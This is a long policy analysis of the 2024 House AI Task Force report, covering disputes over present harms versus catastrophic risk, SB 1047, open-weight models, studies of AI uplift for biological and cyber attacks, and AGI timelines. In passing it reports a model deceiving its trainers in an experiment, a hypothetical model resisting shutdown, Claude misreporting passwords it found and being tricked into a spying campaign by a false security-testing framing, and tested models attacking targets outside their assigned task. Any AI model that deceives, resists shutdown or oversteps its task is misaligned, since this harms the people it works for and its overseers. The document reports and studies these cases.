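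There may also be little warning. A model can gain an ability that its predecessor lacked, and its developer may publish the weights before anyone notices. In an essay on the consequences of congressional inaction, the Center listed what had happened while Congress deliberated for two years. AI systems had become able to produce realistic video, clone a voice from a short recording and operate a computer from images of its screen. Anthropic and the nonprofit Redwood Research had found that a model would deceive the people training it, though in an experiment designed to look for such behaviour. The deception result was the item most relevant to loss of control. Realistic video is relevant to fraud but not much to mass death. The Center also wrongly credited OpenAI with "constitutional AI", a training method that Anthropic had introduced.

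Obernolte replied that the country had "some runway". Progress on tests might not make models more capable of causing harm, and small accidents might give warning before a large one. The fake Biden robocall gave such a warning, but the Federal Communications Commission already had authority over telephone calls. After an equally clear warning about a general-purpose model, nobody in government would have had the power to order the model withdrawn.

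Amina Fazlullah of Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that campaigns on children and technology, drew a similar lesson from social media, where she thought Congress had waited and left users unprotected. She told Iyer and Hendrix that the Task Force's "ex-post" approach, which deals with harm after it occurs, was insufficient for AI safety. The comparison is useful but imperfect, because the harms of social media built up over many years and Congress had plenty of time to see them. That it still failed to act suggests that a longer warning would not necessarily produce a law.

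Rules take years to write and put into effect. thezvi noted, for example, that the Center's own bill gave the new agency 12 months to define the most dangerous class of system and 30 months to set the requirements for deploying one. If Congress had passed the bill on the day the Task Force reported, those requirements might not have been ready until June 2027. Supporters conclude that Congress has to start before the danger is clear.

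Opponents of such rules can also cite Congress's slowness, because a law that takes years to pass may take years to fix. JD Harriman, a patent lawyer, told Fox News that over-regulation had stifled many areas of technology before people fully understood them. The Center's first threshold, 10^24 operations, gives his argument some support. thezvi thought it was already too low when the bill appeared, and a year later the Center was using a spending threshold of $1 billion instead. The bill would have let the agency update its own thresholds, which addresses this problem but adds to the discretion that worried the bill's critics.

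Congress could have started with the part of a law that takes longest, by giving an existing department the power to demand test results and stop a release in an emergency. It could have postponed a permit system, the most expensive part, until those results showed a need for one. The government would then have had some authority if the fears proved justified, and companies would have carried only a modest burden if they proved groundless.

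## The case for putting present harms first

Civil rights and consumer groups also wanted binding rules from Congress, but for harms that AI was already causing. Many of these harms come from systems much simpler than a frontier model. A bank may use one to screen mortgage applications, or a police force to identify a suspect. In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for a theft he had not committed, after facial recognition software matched his driving licence photograph to an image of the thief. Criminals also use AI to clone voices for fraud and to make fake sexual images of real people.

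Some people who put these harms first also claim that talk of catastrophe distracts from them, as Sara Jacobs did before the Task Force first met. That claim needs its own evidence, because a legislator can think discrimination by AI is more urgent without believing that warnings about extinction have delayed a remedy.

### What the groups asked for

Maya Wiley, who leads The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, a coalition of more than 240 national organisations, was one of the experts the Task Force heard. In the coalition's *House Bipartisan AI Task Force Report Recognizes Need for AI Safeguards* (2024), she said that faulty AI had denied people life-saving health care, rejected mortgages for deserving families and jailed people for crimes they didn't commit. She welcomed the report's attention to such harms but found "notable gaps". She wanted regular testing, a ban on biased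 AI, and specific methods for dealing with deepfakes and disinformation that undermine the right to vote.

Damon Hewitt, a civil rights lawyer, spoke on the Task Force's panel on civil rights and civil liberties, according to *Lawyers' Committee Recognizes House Taskforce AI Report Recommendations*, from the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law. He wanted Congress to follow the report immediately with legislation like the AI Civil Rights Act, which Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, had introduced in September 2024. The bill would have barred companies from using discriminatory algorithms in important decisions, such as hiring and lending, and required independent checks before and after companies put algorithms for those decisions into use. The report could not endorse the bill because Task Force members had agreed not to endorse any legislation.

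His colleague Alex Ault complained that people are "kept in the dark" about when AI tools help make decisions that affect them. This helps explain why these groups were not satisfied with existing laws. Discrimination in lending is illegal whether a person or a program does it. But an applicant who doesn't know that a program rejected her, or what data it used, has little chance of proving discrimination. Mandatory testing would make the company check for bias before using the program.

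Cody Venzke of the American Civil Liberties Union praised the Task Force for recognising that AI was "harming people right now" through discrimination and surveillance. He wanted more concrete action, and he asked Congress to leave states free to build on federal protections. The Task Force had recommended only a study of that question before Congress decided it.

Alexandra Reeve Givens, who leads the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights nonprofit, had fewer complaints. She named no omissions from the report in her statement for the collection by Iyer and Hendrix. She focused on the government's use of AI and reminded the incoming Trump administration, whose budget office would write the rules for it, that Congress had demanded those rules since 2020.

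Six other people in the same collection were also mainly concerned with harms already under way.

| Speaker | Organisation | What they still wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Kate Brennan | AI Now Institute | Meaningful remedies for bias and lost jobs; scrutiny of AI's growth in defence, energy and workplaces |
| Willmary Escoto | Access Now | Assessments of an algorithm's effects before anyone uses it; real enforcement powers |
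| Amina Fazlullah | Common Sense Media | Transparency requirements, safety measures from early in development, and a national minimum standard |
| Laura MacCleery | UnidosUS | Assurance that AI decisions are fair; stronger data privacy |
| Alondra Nelson | Center for American Progress | Legislation from the next Congress |
| Courtney Radsch | Center for Journalism and Liberty | Action on market power; clearer copyright law on the material used to train AI |

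Some Task Force members had the same priorities. Valerie Foushee pressed for civil rights and liberties in the report, according to the Washington Examiner's *Foushee's priorities of civil rights, civil liberties in House report*. Yvette Clarke had introduced legislation on deepfakes and algorithmic bias. In a 2024 statement from her office, she said she was pleased with the findings but described the report as a product that "wasn't geared to detail specific legislative recommendations". Clarke and Foushee accepted much the same compromise as Don Beyer and Ted Lieu, who had worried about extinction.

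### Common ground with the other two views

Venzke praised the Task Force for addressing "real, not speculative, harms", as did Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute in almost the same words. But Chilson, like Obernolte, saw the lack of demonstrated harm as a reason for Congress to hold back, while Venzke thought Congress should act because AI had already harmed people.

This is a good argument against the report by the report's own standard. If demonstrable harm is the test for legislation, discrimination by AI meets it, and the members acknowledged that it occurs. They still recommended neither a ban on biased systems nor compulsory testing. Obernolte could answer that agencies already enforce the civil rights laws and that the members advised Congress to give those agencies more expertise. More expertise would help an agency investigate a complaint, but the rejected mortgage applicant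 may never know she has grounds to file one.

The ACLU also praised the members' caution about open-source AI. The members' chapter on open models discussed chemical and biological weapons, so Venzke was in effect endorsing their decision not to restrict those models. But he mentioned open-source AI alongside deepfakes and digital identity, and was probably thinking of free speech and privacy rather than pathogens.

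These groups were closer to the Center for AI Policy on binding rules. Wiley, Escoto and Fazlullah all wanted companies to examine their systems before anyone was hurt, which is also the reasoning behind testing frontier models. Their proposals differ mainly in what companies would have to look for.

Suppose a small firm sells landlords a tenant-screening program that confuses people with the same name. The program might cost a few thousand dollars to build, so a law that covers only models costing more than $100 million to train would not apply to it. Likewise, an audit for discrimination would not show whether a chatbot can help someone grow a virus. Congress would probably need two laws, or one law with two separate parts, and would have to decide which to write first.

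MacCleery came closest, among the groups in the collection, to saying that the catastrophic-risk side had its priorities wrong. She argued that the lack of data privacy posed "the real 'x-risk'", short for existential risk, and feared that targeted disinformation and facial recognition would damage a free and democratic society. But calling the lack of privacy the real existential risk does not show that the risk of catastrophe is small. Most of the other civil rights and consumer advocates did not mention extinction or loss of control, so their statements are evidence of their priorities but not of their views on catastrophe.

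### House Democrats against SB 1047

Several House Democrats made the argument more directly in August 2024, when they opposed SB 1047, the California bill on mass-casualty risks from the most expensive AI models. On 7 August, Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, wrote to the bill's author, state senator Scott Wiener, that it was "heavily skewed toward addressing hypothetical existential risks" (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). She said it largely ignored demonstrable risks, such as misinformation, discrimination, nonconsensual deepfakes, environmental impacts and job losses.

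Eight California Democrats repeated the criticism to Governor Gavin Newsom on 15 August. They were Lofgren, Anna Eshoo, Ro Khanna, Scott Peters, Tony Cárdenas, Ami Bera, Nanette Barragán and Lou Correa. Eshoo and Bera belonged to the Task Force. According to Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024), the eight called the bill "skewed toward addressing extreme misuse scenarios and hypothetical existential risks" and said it neglected demonstrable problems such as disinformation and fake sexual images. Lieu and Jacobs, the other two California Democrats on the Task Force, did not sign. Their absence is hard to interpret, since Jacobs had made a similar argument.

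A committee of the state assembly then amended the bill substantially, but Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) still opposed it in a letter to the assembly's speaker on 19 August. They wrote that it prioritized speculative misuse over misuse that had already occurred, such as scams and nonconsensual pornography. They supported some of its provisions, including whistleblower protections and public reporting by developers. Eshoo had co-sponsored federal AI bills, so she was not opposed to AI rules in general.

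Lofgren and Eshoo had other objections besides the distraction argument. They thought the government should deal with CBRN weapons by controlling the physical tools needed to make them. They also pointed out that Californians could download a model published by a developer in another state. The point about physical tools is serious, but controlling those tools does not help with cyberattacks.

Their argument from the immaturity of AI testing is less consistent. Lofgren wrote in her first letter that no standard tests existed to confirm that a system could cause a "critical harm". She also wrote that there was little scientific evidence of mass casualties from advanced models. Without such tests, however, little evidence was to be expected.

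In a footnote, Lofgren and Eshoo also said that a 2023 paper by Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues had debunked a report of "emergent capabilities" and "sparks of artificial general intelligence" in language models. This overstates the paper, which was about whether models gain abilities suddenly as they grow, and found that many apparent jumps come from the way researchers score the tests. If a test gives no credit until every digit of a sum is right, steady improvement in each digit can look like a sudden leap. Models that improve gradually can still develop dangerous abilities, though there may be more warning.

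Wiener replied to Lofgren in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024) that innovation and public safety were complementary goals. In *Setting the Record Straight*, Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice, a youth advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, found it surprising that members of a Congress "mired in gridlock on federal AI regulation" would try to obstruct a state. Lofgren and Eshoo had argued that states should defer to federal efforts, which is reasonable if those efforts are likely to succeed. Four months later, the Task Force report that Eshoo and Bera had worked on proposed no rules for frontier models.

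Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September, partly because it took no account of whether a system operated in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data. That objection resembled the civil rights groups' approach. Marc Andreessen thanked him for choosing economic growth over "safetyism, doomerism, and decline". People who wanted tougher rules on present harms and people who wanted very few rules had both opposed the bill, and the veto left California without its main proposal on catastrophic risk.

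After this defeat, Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), wrote to the members who had asked for the veto and urged them to lead on the whistleblower protections they had said they supported, according to ARI. He argued that restrictive non-disclosure agreements had kept AI company staff from telling federal officials about risks. These protections would cover an employee who found that a hiring tool was biased as well as one who found that a model could help someone make a weapon, so legislators could support them without first agreeing on which danger mattered more.

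### Whether one danger crowds out the other

California's record in 2024 suggests that attention to catastrophe doesn't have to prevent action on present harms. Besides SB 1047, the legislature passed 17 AI bills that Newsom signed, on subjects including deepfakes, data transparency and the labelling of AI content, as Tony Samp of DLA Piper told Roll Call. It passed them while it was also considering SB 1047. Most were narrower than the AI Civil Rights Act, though, and a broad law against algorithmic discrimination would have needed far more of legislators' time.

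The eight Democrats complained that SB 1047 ignored deepfakes and misinformation, but almost any targeted law leaves out other harms. A bill against voice-cloning fraud does nothing about pathogens, and few people would call that a defect. The complaint matters only if SB 1047 displaced something better, and the letters didn't identify any bill it had displaced.

The Task Force's report supports the same conclusion. It has separate chapters on civil rights and civil liberties, data privacy, and content authenticity, but none on advanced AI. The chapter that discusses weapons is seven pages long and contains only four of the 89 recommendations, so dropping it would have freed very little space for discrimination or fraud. Radsch complained that the members had relegated competition policy to an appendix of subjects for future work, but that appendix doesn't list AGI at all.

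Civil rights groups got more space in the report but no binding rules. Escoto said the recommendations covered human oversight, discriminatory AI, stronger regulators, transparency and standards, but she still saw a need for assessments before deployment and real enforcement power. Advocates of rules on catastrophic risk got fewer pages and a similar result. The members did hardly anything about extinction, so fear of it cannot easily explain why they proposed no ban on biased systems. Their preference for incremental laws and their need for unanimity explain both outcomes better. Brennan instead blamed the report's slant, calling it "heavily tipped in favor of AI adoption and acceleration".

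Page counts are an imperfect measure of attention. The members may have spent many hours with Altman, Tegmark and Andreessen on dangers that barely appear in the report, hours they could not spend hearing from a victim of a wrongful arrest. The public debate of 2023 may also have led reporters and donors to neglect discrimination, but the report's contents cannot show whether it did.

Present harms and catastrophic risk most plausibly compete for the time of individual legislators. Lieu's facial recognition bill took his office more than two years, and an office that works at that pace cannot take on many subjects. But the Task Force had 24 members with different interests, so Clarke could work on deepfakes and algorithmic bias while Beyer worked on disclosure of how companies train large models, and neither had to give up a bill for the other's.

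## Whether AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks were speculative

Lawmakers could see that no federal agency had authority over a chatbot that teaches people to make weapons, whether or not they feared a catastrophe, but they disagreed about whether such a chatbot existed or soon would. The Task Force's members leaned towards doubt. They called advanced AI cyberattacks "largely speculative" and proposed no limits on open-weight models. They advised Congress to restrict the physical tools for making CBRN weapons rather than information that people could already get without AI.

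In December 2024 the members had only a few small studies to rely on. Evidence since then has weakened their position on cyberattacks much more than their position on biological weapons.

### What a new model adds

The members' view of both threats depended on marginal risk, the risk that a model adds to what was already possible. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) sets out a method for assessing it. An analyst names the threat and the likely attacker, then works out how much of the harm would happen without the model and how society already defends against it. After that, the analyst looks for evidence of what an open model adds, asks how easily defenders could adapt, and states the assumptions behind the answer.

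When they applied this method to seven earlier studies of misuse, on subjects from phishing to biological weapons, they found six incomplete. They added that an incomplete study could still be right, but that it could not by itself establish that open models had made society less safe.

The method can produce findings against open models. Kapoor and colleagues concluded that open image generators had considerably increased the risk of fake sexual images, because amateurs could now make pictures of a specific person. They judged the added risk from automated searches for software flaws to be low. Several of the 25 authors worked for organisations that publish or host open models, including Meta and Hugging Face, which gave them some interest in the low-risk conclusion but not in the one about fake images.

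Biden's Executive Order 14110 had also told the Commerce Department to study open-weight models. The department gave the job to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), its agency for telecommunications and internet policy. NTIA published its *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights Report* on 30 July 2024, drawing on 332 public comments. In the report's *Background* chapter, the agency counted a risk as marginal only if it exceeded the risk from closed models, from other technology such as search engines, and from open models already released.

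Suppose 1,000 amateur hackers each try to break into a hospital's computers. A company is about to publish a new open-weight model, and 20 of the hackers would succeed with its help. All the numbers in the table are invented.

| What the hackers could use instead | Successful break-ins | What the new open model adds |
|---|---|---|
| Search engines and free hacking tools | 10 | 10 |
| A closed model with the company's safeguards | 14 | 6 |
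| The best open-weight model already published | 17 | 3 |

By NTIA's definition, the new model's marginal risk is three of the 20 break-ins, since hackers could manage the other 17 with a model that nobody can withdraw. A law against publishing the new model could prevent at most those three.

The definition misses risk that builds up as developers keep publishing models. If each new open model enables three more break-ins than the last, five releases will raise the number from 17 to 32, although no single release looks very dangerous. NTIA recognized part of this problem when it warned that the existence of other unsafe systems does not make it wise to release one more. A legislator could avoid the problem by also comparing each model with a fixed starting point, such as what people could do before chatbots.

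A small marginal risk can justify a restriction if the harm is large enough. For example, three extra successes at making a pandemic virus would be intolerable, even though three extra break-ins at a hospital may be tolerable. Kapoor and colleagues said that their method could not settle whether a risk justified a restriction, because it did not weigh the risks of publishing a model against the benefits. The method also left out dangers that nobody had yet thought of, and they did not consider AI takeover.

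### From insufficient evidence to "no reason"

NTIA found that the evidence was not sufficient to decide either that restrictions on open models were warranted or that they would never be appropriate. Less than five months later, the Task Force concluded that there was "no reason" to restrict open models.

This was defensible advice for Congress in December 2024. NTIA's *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* also advised against restrictions "at this time". If the people who want a restriction have to prove their case and can't, developers remain free to publish.

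The members' conclusion goes further than the evidence supports. Unclear evidence may justify delaying action, but it does not show that there is no reason for concern, and it is normally a reason to gather more evidence. NTIA had given several reasons for concern, including how easily users can strip an open model's safeguards.

NTIA also pointed out that proof of danger might come only after developers had built or released a model with the dangerous ability. If they had already published its weights, a restriction would come too late for that model.

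The agency therefore planned for the possibility that its advice would become wrong. It wanted the government to encourage testing standards and, if appropriate, compel audits and disclosure. It also wanted officials to set thresholds for action, measure how quickly open models catch up with closed ones, and maintain enough expertise to judge the results. Officials could then restrict access to a model if the evidence justified it.

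The Task Force adopted only some of this. It asked Congress to keep monitoring the risks of open models and to support evaluation standards, so it probably meant that restrictions were not yet justified. But it set no threshold and recommended no mandatory audits. Its advice on models that existed in 2024 was almost the same as NTIA's, but its advice on future models was quite different.

Others also reported only half of NTIA's finding. PBS's *White House says no need to restrict open source AI for now* quoted the agency's finding that the evidence was "not sufficient" to warrant restrictions, though it also mentioned the call for monitoring. Mozilla (2024), which supports open models and had sent a speaker to the Task Force, welcomed the members' conclusion as an echo of NTIA's. It described the conclusion as "insufficient evidence" to justify restrictions, which is more careful than "no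 reason" and closer to NTIA's finding.

### Controlling tools instead of information

The members' advice on CBRN weapons was sensible if a number of claims about such weapons were true.

One is that information is not the main obstacle for an attacker. This had good support in 2024. NTIA noted that an attacker must still produce the pathogen, toxin or chemical, which takes expertise and laboratory equipment. Kapoor and colleagues similarly suggested that governments might do more good by intervening at later stages of an attack. But some of that expertise is hands-on skill, and AI might teach part of it by acting as the kind of coach the Center for AI Policy feared.

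The members also assumed that models mostly repeat what is already in books and on the internet, which was a fair description of chatbots in 2024. NTIA distinguished chatbots from biological design tools, which are AI systems that scientists use to design new proteins or organisms. These tools can produce information that nobody has published. The members' advice about information "already available" does not cover new designs. Their separate advice to judge CBRN threats by capability could cover them, but only if somebody tests the tools.

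Congress must also be able to restrict the physical tools. It largely can for nuclear weapons, because an attacker needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which are very hard to make and which governments guard closely. Biology is harder to control because universities, hospitals and companies around the world use the same equipment an attacker would, and someone with a small sample of a living organism can grow more.

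The most practical control for biology is gene-synthesis screening, in which companies that make DNA to order check what was ordered and who ordered it. In 2024 most of this screening was voluntary. The Biden administration had published a framework that would make it a condition of federal research funding, but this would not have bound privately funded buyers. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework. Members of Congress have introduced bills to require sellers to screen, but as of early October 2026 Congress does not appear to have passed one.

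This weakens the members' argument considerably. If physical controls are the reason for leaving models alone, Congress needs to enact them. The members can reasonably say that they recommended the right approach and the rest of Congress was slow to follow it. But until Congress acts, the country relies on companies that screen voluntarily, on criminal law, and on the difficulty of the laboratory work.

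### Tests of AI help with biology

RAND, a research organisation that does much of its work for the US government, ran the best-known early test of whether AI makes biological attacks easier. In a 2023 interim paper, its researchers reported that AI could generate concerning text but left the practical effect of that text to later research, according to the abstract reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *The AI and Biological Weapons Threat*.

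In the final study, *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) asked teams to play attackers planning a biological attack. Some teams could use only the internet, and others could also use a large language model. Teams had up to seven weeks, and each member could work at most 80 hours. Experts then judged how viable the plans were. DailyAI reported that the teams with a model did slightly worse and that no team produced a workable plan. RAND concluded that the models of the time "did not measurably change the risk" of such an attack.

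OpenAI published its own trial a week after RAND's. It recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students, and gave half of each group access to GPT-4 as well as the internet. Participants answered questions about making a biological threat, and experts marked the answers out of ten for accuracy. On average, biologists with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher than those without it, and students with GPT-4 scored 0.25 points higher than those without it. Neither difference was statistically significant, so chance could easily explain both.

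Both studies tested what people could work out on paper, so they could not show whether a chatbot would help in a laboratory. They were also small. OpenAI's comparison had only 25 biologists in each group, so a modest but real benefit might not have been statistically significant.

NTIA overstated these results in July 2024 when it wrote that "no current models" offered any uplift (extra help from a model) over the internet on CBRN tasks. The studies had only failed to find a clear uplift. The Task Force had the same evidence, which supported its members' view that models were not yet dangerous more strongly than it supported confidence about the next few years. Mouton himself cautioned that the failure of current models did not rule out later success, DailyAI reported.

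A much better test came after the Task Force had finished. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) tested 153 people with very little laboratory experience over eight weeks in a laboratory. Of these, 77 were chosen at random to use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet, while the other 76 had only the internet. The novices worked with harmless materials on five tasks that together resembled the process of making a virus. Their only training was in safety and, for four hours, in how to use language models.

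Only four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The clearest benefit was in growing human cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it. People with AI also succeeded about six days sooner. On the harder work of assembling DNA, the models often gave wrong answers. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

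The result doesn't rule out an effect of AI. Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming that about 19% of people without AI and 40% of people with it would finish the core tasks. Since so few finished, the trial had only about a one in three chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success. In a later analysis that pooled all five tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also got further through nearly every stage of the work, even when they didn't finish.

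For the core tasks alone, the upper end of the estimate was 2.35, which would mean AI raises the success rate from 6.6% to roughly 15%. That increase would matter a great deal in a large population of determined attackers, but the estimate is also compatible with no benefit.

The trial is the best evidence so far on whether AI can replace an experienced colleague, and it supports the members' view that laboratory skill remains a serious obstacle. It may understate the difficulty of a real attack, because participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the tasks into a single project. It may also understate how much AI can help, because many participants made limited use of the models, and 40% of those with AI never showed the models a photograph of their work. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, was one of two funders with a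 representative on the advisory board, but neither controlled the design, and the researchers registered their main plans in advance.

By the time of the trial, Anthropic and OpenAI had begun to treat the danger as possibly real. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training make CBRN weapons. OpenAI placed ChatGPT agent in its "High" category for biology and chemistry in July, and GPT-5 in August. Both companies called these steps precautions.

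The trial's results are fairly easy to reconcile with the companies' precautions. The models that the novices used included Opus 4 and, from partway through the trial, GPT-5, both without the filters that the companies normally use to block dangerous answers. The companies had said that they could not exclude a large uplift, and the trial made a very large one unlikely. A developer can't run an eight-week laboratory trial before every release, so some caution before the evidence was in was reasonable.

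Models have improved since then. In June 2026 Anthropic wrote in its *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* that, without safeguards, Mythos 5 "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". It did not think the model had reached the company's threshold for helping to create novel chemical or biological weapons. Well-resourced actors could hire the skilled people whom the trial's novices lacked. This is the company's judgement of its own model, and nobody appears to have repeated the laboratory trial with models from 2026.

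### Cyberattacks

The evidence about cyberattacks in 2024 also gave members reason for doubt. Kapoor and colleagues knew of no case in which criminals had successfully used open models to automate the search for software flaws. NTIA thought the added risk "remains unclear" and probably depended on the kind of attack and the attacker's skill. Free hacking tools were already easy to find, and the agency expected the largest near-term gains in phishing and similar deception.

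However, "unclear" does not mean "speculative." An official who thinks a risk is unclear will probably want someone to measure it, while a legislator who hears that it is speculative may move on to another subject.

In November 2025, eleven months after the report, Anthropic said that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used the company's Claude Code tool to try to spy on about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. The attackers got into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the work and that people stepped in at only a few important points in each attack. The attackers had persuaded the model that it was helping with legitimate security testing.

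Some security researchers complained that Anthropic had published too little technical detail for others to check its account. The company reported that Claude had sometimes claimed to have found passwords that did not work, so the attackers still had to verify its results. Even allowing for some exaggeration, this attack came much closer than any before the end of December 2024 to the kind the members had doubted, in which AI does difficult work with little human help.

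Claude is a closed model, so the members could correctly say that restrictions on open models would not have stopped the campaign. But Anthropic noticed the activity, banned the accounts and warned the victims. If the attackers had run an equally capable open model on their own computers, no company would have been monitoring their use of it.

OpenAI's classifications changed even faster. In February 2026, as a precaution, it treated a model as "High" risk in cybersecurity for the first time, GPT-5.3-Codex. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, it named GPT-6 Astra its first model at the "Critical" level, the highest in its safety framework. A model reaches that level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help. OpenAI gave only a small group of testers access to the model's full cyber abilities, and the public version refuses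 advanced cyber requests.

Outside tests are more persuasive than a company's own claims, because the company may have commercial reasons to advertise a powerful model. The UK's AI Security Institute tested an early version of Astra with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). In 29.2% of runs, the model carried out a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that other people will install. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, did so in 6.3% of runs. The testers had not asked for Astra's attacks, and the targets were outside the assigned task. The attacks took place in a simulation that probably had weaker defences than a large bank or a power company.

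In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the real systems of Hugging Face, so by that autumn AI-run cyberattacks could no longer reasonably be called speculative. A cyberattack that uses AI to kill large numbers of people is still hypothetical. The known attacks are evidence that AI systems can break into computers, but not of how much harm would follow. Shutting down a hospital's computers, for example, may or may not lead to deaths.

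The members' phrase fairly summarized what anyone had demonstrated in 2024, but it was a poor guide to the next two years. By their standard of demonstrable harm, cyberattacks now qualify for Congress's attention.

AI can also help defenders. Kapoor and colleagues based their low estimate of the cyber risk on the explicit assumption that defenders would continue to have better access to the best tools and would invest in using them. OpenAI is trying to preserve that better access by limiting Astra's full abilities to selected testers. Ensuring that defenders invest is harder, since a small hospital may have one person who looks after its computers.

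### How far behind open models are

A closed model's dangerous abilities become much harder to contain once an open model can match them. The open-model lag is the time it takes for an open model to do so. NTIA's *Risks and Benefits of Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* suggested that the government treat the abilities of leading closed models as an early warning, because open models were likely to match them "within months or years".

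In 2024, the agency's commenters disagreed about how long the lag was. The Center for AI Policy estimated about a year and a half. Unlearn.AI, which uses AI in medical trials, estimated six months to a year. Stability AI, which publishes open models, said open developers had taken about 28 months to approach GPT-2 but only about eight to rival GPT-3.5. Meta and Hugging Face thought nobody could give a general figure.

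The gap seems to have narrowed after that. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models lagged the best closed ones by about three months on average. Scores from late September 2026 are less favorable to open models. On Artificial Analysis's index of general ability, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 in its strongest setting, while the Chinese company Xiaomi claimed 46.3 for its MiMo-V2.6-Pro, the leading open-weight model. A difference in scores cannot be converted directly into months. General ability also doesn't establish how good a model is at breaking into computers, which needs a separate test.

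For cyberattacks, the lag is roughly how long defenders can use the best tools before attackers can run similar ones without supervision. Three months may be enough for a large software company to find and fix flaws in its own products, but probably not for a hospital that replaces its software every few years. For biology, the lag matters because Anthropic's statement about Mythos 5 described the model without its safeguards, which is how an attacker would run an open model.

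The lag is the best reason to think the members were too relaxed about open models, but the strongest argument that a ban would have failed is that Chinese companies now make the leading ones. NTIA's *Policy Approaches* noted that the risks would persist if other capable countries did not restrict model weights too. In 2024 an American restriction would have fallen mainly on Meta, the developer of Llama. By September 2026 the closest open-weight rivals to Xiaomi's model, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, were also Chinese. Anyone, including American attackers, could have downloaded those models whatever Congress had done.

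A ban on publishing American models might still have slowed the Chinese developers somewhat, since NTIA thought foreign companies could learn from American open models. But it would have deprived American researchers and start-ups of the benefits the members wanted to protect. Following NTIA's advice to measure the lag and test the leading models would have harmed them much less. The government could then have told hospitals and power companies roughly how long they had to prepare, including for models that no American law could keep off the internet.

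## Whether Congress could wait: AGI timelines and loss of control

The Task Force's incremental approach, like Obernolte's belief that the country had "some runway", makes sense if AI systems show clear signs of danger well before they can cause a catastrophe, but much less sense if people could lose control of a system with little notice.

### The argument for waiting

The members didn't set out their reasoning step by step, but a sympathetic version goes roughly like this. AI systems improve gradually, so a dangerous tendency will first appear in a weak form. Congress will hear about it when testers notice it or it causes a small accident. Legislators can then write a law against a problem they understand, before developers build a system that could do much worse.

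Aviation is a good precedent for waiting. Many of the rules that make flying safe came from investigations of crashes and near misses, and nobody could have written them in 1910. Waiting also does little harm if AGI is decades away, because Congress would have time to try a law, see it fail and try another.

For waiting to work with AI, someone has to be able to detect the danger, and the task force's members knew that AI testing was immature. Loss of control is particularly hard to test for, because a system that would deceive its operators might also behave well whenever it recognised a test.

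The people who detect the danger also need to tell someone outside the company. Airlines must report accidents, and federal investigators have a legal right to examine the wreckage. In December 2024, the nearest equivalent for frontier models was the reporting requirement in Biden's short-lived executive order, and the Task Force did not ask Congress to make that requirement law.

Congress then has to legislate faster than developers improve their systems. Suppose a company's testers find in January 2027 that a new model tries to avoid being switched off. The company takes three months to confirm this and inform the government. Congress takes two years to pass a law. An agency takes another 30 months to set the requirements, as the Center for AI Policy's model bill allowed. The rules take effect in October 2031, 57 months after the discovery. According to the Task Force's report, it takes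 about six months to produce a new model, so the company could have produced nine more by then.

Most of those 57 months would pass after the warning, but an official who already had the power to stop a release could act within weeks. The argument for waiting therefore depends at least as much on how quickly the government can respond as on when AGI will arrive.

### What the witnesses and their companies expected

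Several of the Task Force's guests, or people at their companies, had spoken publicly about when AGI might arrive before the report came out. Toner (2024) gave the fullest account of opinion inside the industry in *Written testimony of Helen Toner*, where she told senators that many scientists and engineers at companies trying to build AGI thought they could do it within 10 or 20 years, and some in as little as one to three. She gave no date of her own and said she did not know how long the country had to prepare.

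William Saunders, a former OpenAI employee who was not among the Task Force's listed speakers, testified at the same hearing. In *Written Testimony of William Saunders* (2024), he quoted OpenAI's definition of AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". He thought a company could build such a system in as little as three years, according to The Decoder's *AGI system could be built in as little as three years*.

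A week later Altman published an essay saying that *superintelligence*, meaning AI far more capable than people, might arrive in "a few thousand days" (Morris 2024, *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence could be just 'a few thousand days' away*). If "a few" means two to four, that means between 2030 and 2035. He conceded that it might take longer, as The Decoder's *OpenAI chief Sam Altman predicts "Intelligence Age" will bring "next leap in prosperity"* noted.

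Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in October 2024 that what he called powerful AI could come as early as 2026, though it could take much longer. Jack Clark, another Anthropic co-founder, met the Task Force. Tegmark usually cited other people's forecasts. In a 2023 TED talk, he said forecasters had moved their estimates for AGI from decades away to a few years.

The best-known expert survey of the time suggested a later date. In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 AI researchers when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. The combined forecast, published in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), gave a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047.

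| Source | Date | What the estimate was about | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace's survey of researchers | Late 2023 | Machines better and cheaper than people at every task | 10% by 2027, 50% by 2047 |
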